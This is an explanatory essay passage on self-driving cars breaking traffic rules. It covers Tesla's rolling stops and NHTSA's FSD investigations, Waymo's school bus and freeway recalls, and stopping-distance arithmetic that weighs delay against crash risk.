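Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the rolling-stop feature on Twitter, writing that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), and Tesla knew of no collisions. Musk had a point about speed, because at 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 1.8 m, so it can still respond to almost anything it detects. But the conditions for rolling through a junction depended on the same detection. If the software missed a cyclist, it would treat the junction as clear and the car would roll through. A full stop would have helped most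 in that case, because it would have given the sensors another second or two to detect the cyclist.

The feature also saved little time. Slowing from 2.5 m/s to a stop and speeding up again at 2 m/s² takes about 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through. With the invented crash penalty of a billion seconds from the puddle example, that saving justifies a crash risk of at most 1 in 800 million per rolling stop. The cars would have needed about 2.4 billion rolling stops without a crash, or roughly 45,000 for every car in the recall, to show with 95% confidence that the risk was lower. Many crashes at this speed would be minor, which would reduce the number of stops needed considerably. A clean record over 15 months is therefore weak evidence for Musk's claim.

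After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the rolling-stop function in 53,822 cars. Several American states let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign, and Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* mentions studies that found fewer crashes as a result. Part of the benefit comes from cyclists getting ahead of cars, where drivers can see them, so the finding doesn't carry over to a Tesla. But those states changed the rule openly, which is what Gerdes and D'Amato want car makers to ask for when they think a rule is pointless.

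Disabling the 2020 feature didn't end the problem. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Beta software, and the regulator's examples again included incomplete stops, along with driving straight on from a turn-only lane (Fortune, 2023). The software also didn't always follow speed limits. Tesla could switch off the 2020 feature, but if an end-to-end network learns rolling stops from drivers, its developers have to retrain it or add a rule that overrides it.

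### Red lights and double yellow lines

NHTSA opened a much broader investigation of Tesla's supervised software on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million cars. The person at the wheel remains responsible for obeying the law, so the agency is asking in particular whether the software breaks rules too suddenly for that person to step in. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened the case, counts 58 incidents. They include 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most fall into three groups, with some overlap:

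| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Media reports | Crash reports that manufacturers must file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Most of these are allegations, but several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Working with the state's police and transport authority, the agency found indications that the problem there might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since acted on it.

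Common driving habits are an unlikely explanation for some of the red-light cases. Many drivers speed up for an amber light, but few stop at a red one and then drive into the junction, as some of the Teslas apparently did. Repeated failures at one junction also suggest that the software was misreading the signals or layout there. The crossings of double yellow lines are harder to explain. A car that crosses them while driving straight ahead may be going around an obstacle, as many people would, or it may have lost track of the markings, and an owner's complaint seldom shows which.

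NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, asks for a timeline of each crash showing how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether the map data conflicted with them, and what the car planned to do. This evidence could show why a car ran a red light. The fault lies in the software's priorities or a learned habit if it classified the light as red and planned to go anyway, and in perception if it classified the light as green. The distinction may be less clean with an end-to-end network, because the light shown on the car's screen may not be what determined its steering and braking.

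By the time of the letter, the agency had 62 complaints. It also asked how many miles the cars had driven with the software engaged, a figure needed to calculate a violation rate from the complaints. The case was still a preliminary evaluation, and neither document contains a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation to an engineering analysis, but that one concerns how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility, not traffic violations. Outsiders may not learn much from the crash reports either, because the public versions are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised this problem in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

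### Alleged speeding near schools

The evidence about Tesla's driverless taxis is thinner still. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied three video links. The agency lists no crashes or injuries. As of 13 October, it had not decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

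If the cars did speed, they may have misread the limit. A school zone's lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light flashes, so a car can wrongly apply the road's normal limit when the lower one is in force. Claims Journal reported in September that a Belgian safety group had found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. That makes this explanation more plausible, though the robotaxis use different software. The network could instead have learned to speed from drivers who don't slow down for schools, or Tesla could allow a margin above the limit, as it does in some driving profiles it offers owners.

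A video of a car passing a flashing 20 mph sign at 30 mph fits all of these explanations. The car's log of the limit it detected would help most to distinguish them. Investigators could also drive the same car past the same sign with and without other traffic. If it speeds only when the cars around it do, it is probably matching their speed. If it also speeds on an empty road, either it missed the sign or its software allows some speeding.

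Whatever the cause, the danger is easy to calculate. Suppose a child steps out 12 m ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s²:

| Speed of the car | Distance it needs to stop | Speed when it reaches the child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | Stops in time |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 13 mph |
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | 23 mph |

The car that was doing 30 mph hits the child at more than 20 mph, the speed the slower car was doing before it braked. Driving at 30 mph instead of 20 mph saves the passengers about 15 seconds over a 400 m school zone.

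### Whether keeping up with traffic is safer

Many drivers would accept that reasoning near a school but reject it on a freeway, where a car that keeps to the limit can feel like an obstacle. A serious safety argument supports that feeling. Suppose the limit is 65 mph, everyone else drives at 75, and the lanes alongside hold 20 cars per mile. A car that obeys the limit is 10 mph slower than the rest, so 200 cars an hour overtake it, or about three for every mile it drives. Each of them may have to change lanes or brake. At 70 mph the figure falls to about 1.4 per mile, and at 75 mph nobody needs to overtake.

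The argument for keeping to a 65 mph limit when traffic is moving at 75 is that the slower car is safer in an emergency. A car at 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy than one at 65. If both come upon a stopped queue about 85 m ahead, react in half a second and brake at 6 m/s², the slower car stops just in time, while the faster one hits the queue at 39 mph. Driving at 75 saves about 7 seconds per mile.

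These calculations can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on how often overtaking ends in a crash and how often something blocks the lane. But they suggest that the case for matching the speed of traffic applies mainly to freeways with several lanes, where speed differences cause many of the conflicts and nobody should be on foot. In a school zone there is little overtaking to prevent, and the person at risk is not part of the traffic flow.

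On a freeway, a developer can also have the car keep to the speed limit in the slowest lane. Trucks and cautious drivers already use that lane, so the speed difference is smaller, and faster cars have room to pass. Merging and exiting traffic makes this solution imperfect, but staying in the slowest lane removes much of the reason to speed.

Matching the speed of traffic may be safer for a single car but worse for a large fleet. One car driving at 65 mph among thousands at 75 is a hazard because of the difference in speed. A few hundred cars at 65 on the same road would slow some of the drivers behind them, which would reduce that difference. If they all matched the traffic instead, they would help keep it at 75. A cost function learned from recordings of individual drivers contains no evidence about how a fleet affects the speed of traffic.

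### Waymo and the fear of being in the way

A driverless taxi that yields too readily holds up other traffic, and Waymo has designed its cars to avoid this to some extent. For example, the company said in its NHTSA filing that it designed the feature behind the school bus recall to "avoid impeding progress of priority vehicles". Waymo deliberately chose more assertive driving, which is a good choice in most traffic because a bus full of people shouldn't have to wait for an overly cautious taxi.

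The first known failure happened on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On video that would look like an impatient driver's rolling stop, but the company said the car drove on because its software had judged it to be in the way. If so, the failure came from misjudging the scene and from a chosen priority on getting out of the way, rather than from a human habit.

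Before deciding on a recall that December, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It is unclear from the filing how much weight the board gave this, and Waymo recalled the software anyway. Relying on the comparison is risky because if many drivers pass stopped buses, a company's own violations look better without children crossing the road being any safer.

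The recall may not have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 Waymo cars, into whether the software update had failed to stop them passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The update was supposed to make the cars prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way. Since the violations continued, either the update didn't work as intended or some of them have another cause.

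### The police traffic break and the freeway ban

Something similar happened on freeways, where 13 incidents led to Waymo's recall in the summer of 2026. In its filing with NHTSA, the company said that six cars in Phoenix had failed to recognise ramp closure signs. It left open whether priorities or recognition had been at fault in the seven Bay Area cars that drove between cones into closed lanes. The remedy addressed both and made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, and Waymo began reopening freeway routes to the public a month later, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported.

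On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280 while officers were clearing debris. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating, until officers closed the gap with their cars. The Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

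The car can't have learned this from ordinary drivers, who almost always stay behind flashing lights. Hogan was also confused by a first traffic break, but slowed down and stayed back. The most natural explanation is that the software didn't recognise what the patrol cars were doing, since a gap beside slow vehicles is usually a chance to overtake. But the hesitation would also fit software that recognised the police and gave too much weight to making progress. The highway patrol's statement covers only how officers enforced the break, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations.

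Common practice and the law agreed in this case, because drivers must follow police directions even when they conflict with signs and markings. A car programmed with only the posted rules would have treated the lane as open, with a speed limit well above the speed of the traffic. To obey the traffic code strictly, the software therefore also has to detect when somebody with authority has suspended the posted rules.

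California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited the traffic break, but Rivers quotes its spokesperson as saying that it found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. The California restriction stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

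Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no software fix yet, so it kept the cars off freeways. In a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, the company said that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances", but this doesn't explain the cause. Since the summer update had already given construction zones a higher priority, the problem now seems more likely to be that the cars fail to recognise them, though Waymo's statement doesn't confirm this.

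The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and the evidence more clearly suggests a failure to understand the scene. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. A human driver would assume that an instruction to wait still applied. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

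Regulators can reduce the need for this interpretation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. An electronic notice of such a zone is far easier for software to follow than a weaving patrol car. It would work well for a long construction closure, but less well for a traffic break, which moves along the freeway and may be over in minutes. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the Interstate 280 incident.

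### Counting excessive caution

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so keeping them off freeways does harm that doesn't appear in any recall report. If the ban adds ten minutes to each of 10,000 trips a day, it causes 6 million seconds of delay daily, or about 2.2 billion a year. At the official American prices used earlier, one death counts as much as 2.3 billion seconds of delay, so the ban would have to prevent about one death a year to justify the delay. The ban also moves the cars onto local streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. The DMV could reasonably answer that road workers shouldn't face avoidable danger to save other people time, and that the ban lasts only until Waymo fixes the fault.

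The same weighting of delay against risk applies to a car that won't move. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes. For that passenger alone, the delay weighs as much as a 1.3-in-a-million risk of death. If the cars had stopped to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of death, they were too cautious by a factor of 13, and by more if other people were also waiting. If they had stopped for a flood or a fallen power line, the wait may have been justified. Anyone judging a blockage, like anyone judging a violation, therefore needs to know what the cars had detected.

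Public records cover traffic violations better than excessive caution, which makes the two hard to compare. A car that runs a red light can prompt a citation, a complaint to NHTSA and, if it crashes, a report that its maker has to file, while a car that waits too long may prompt only an angry video. The official record therefore gives companies a reason to make their cars more cautious, even as passengers and the drivers behind them press for the opposite, mostly out of public view. Companies could publish how many minutes their cars block lanes per million miles, along with their traffic violations over the same distance. Regulators could then check whether an update that reduced one had increased the other.
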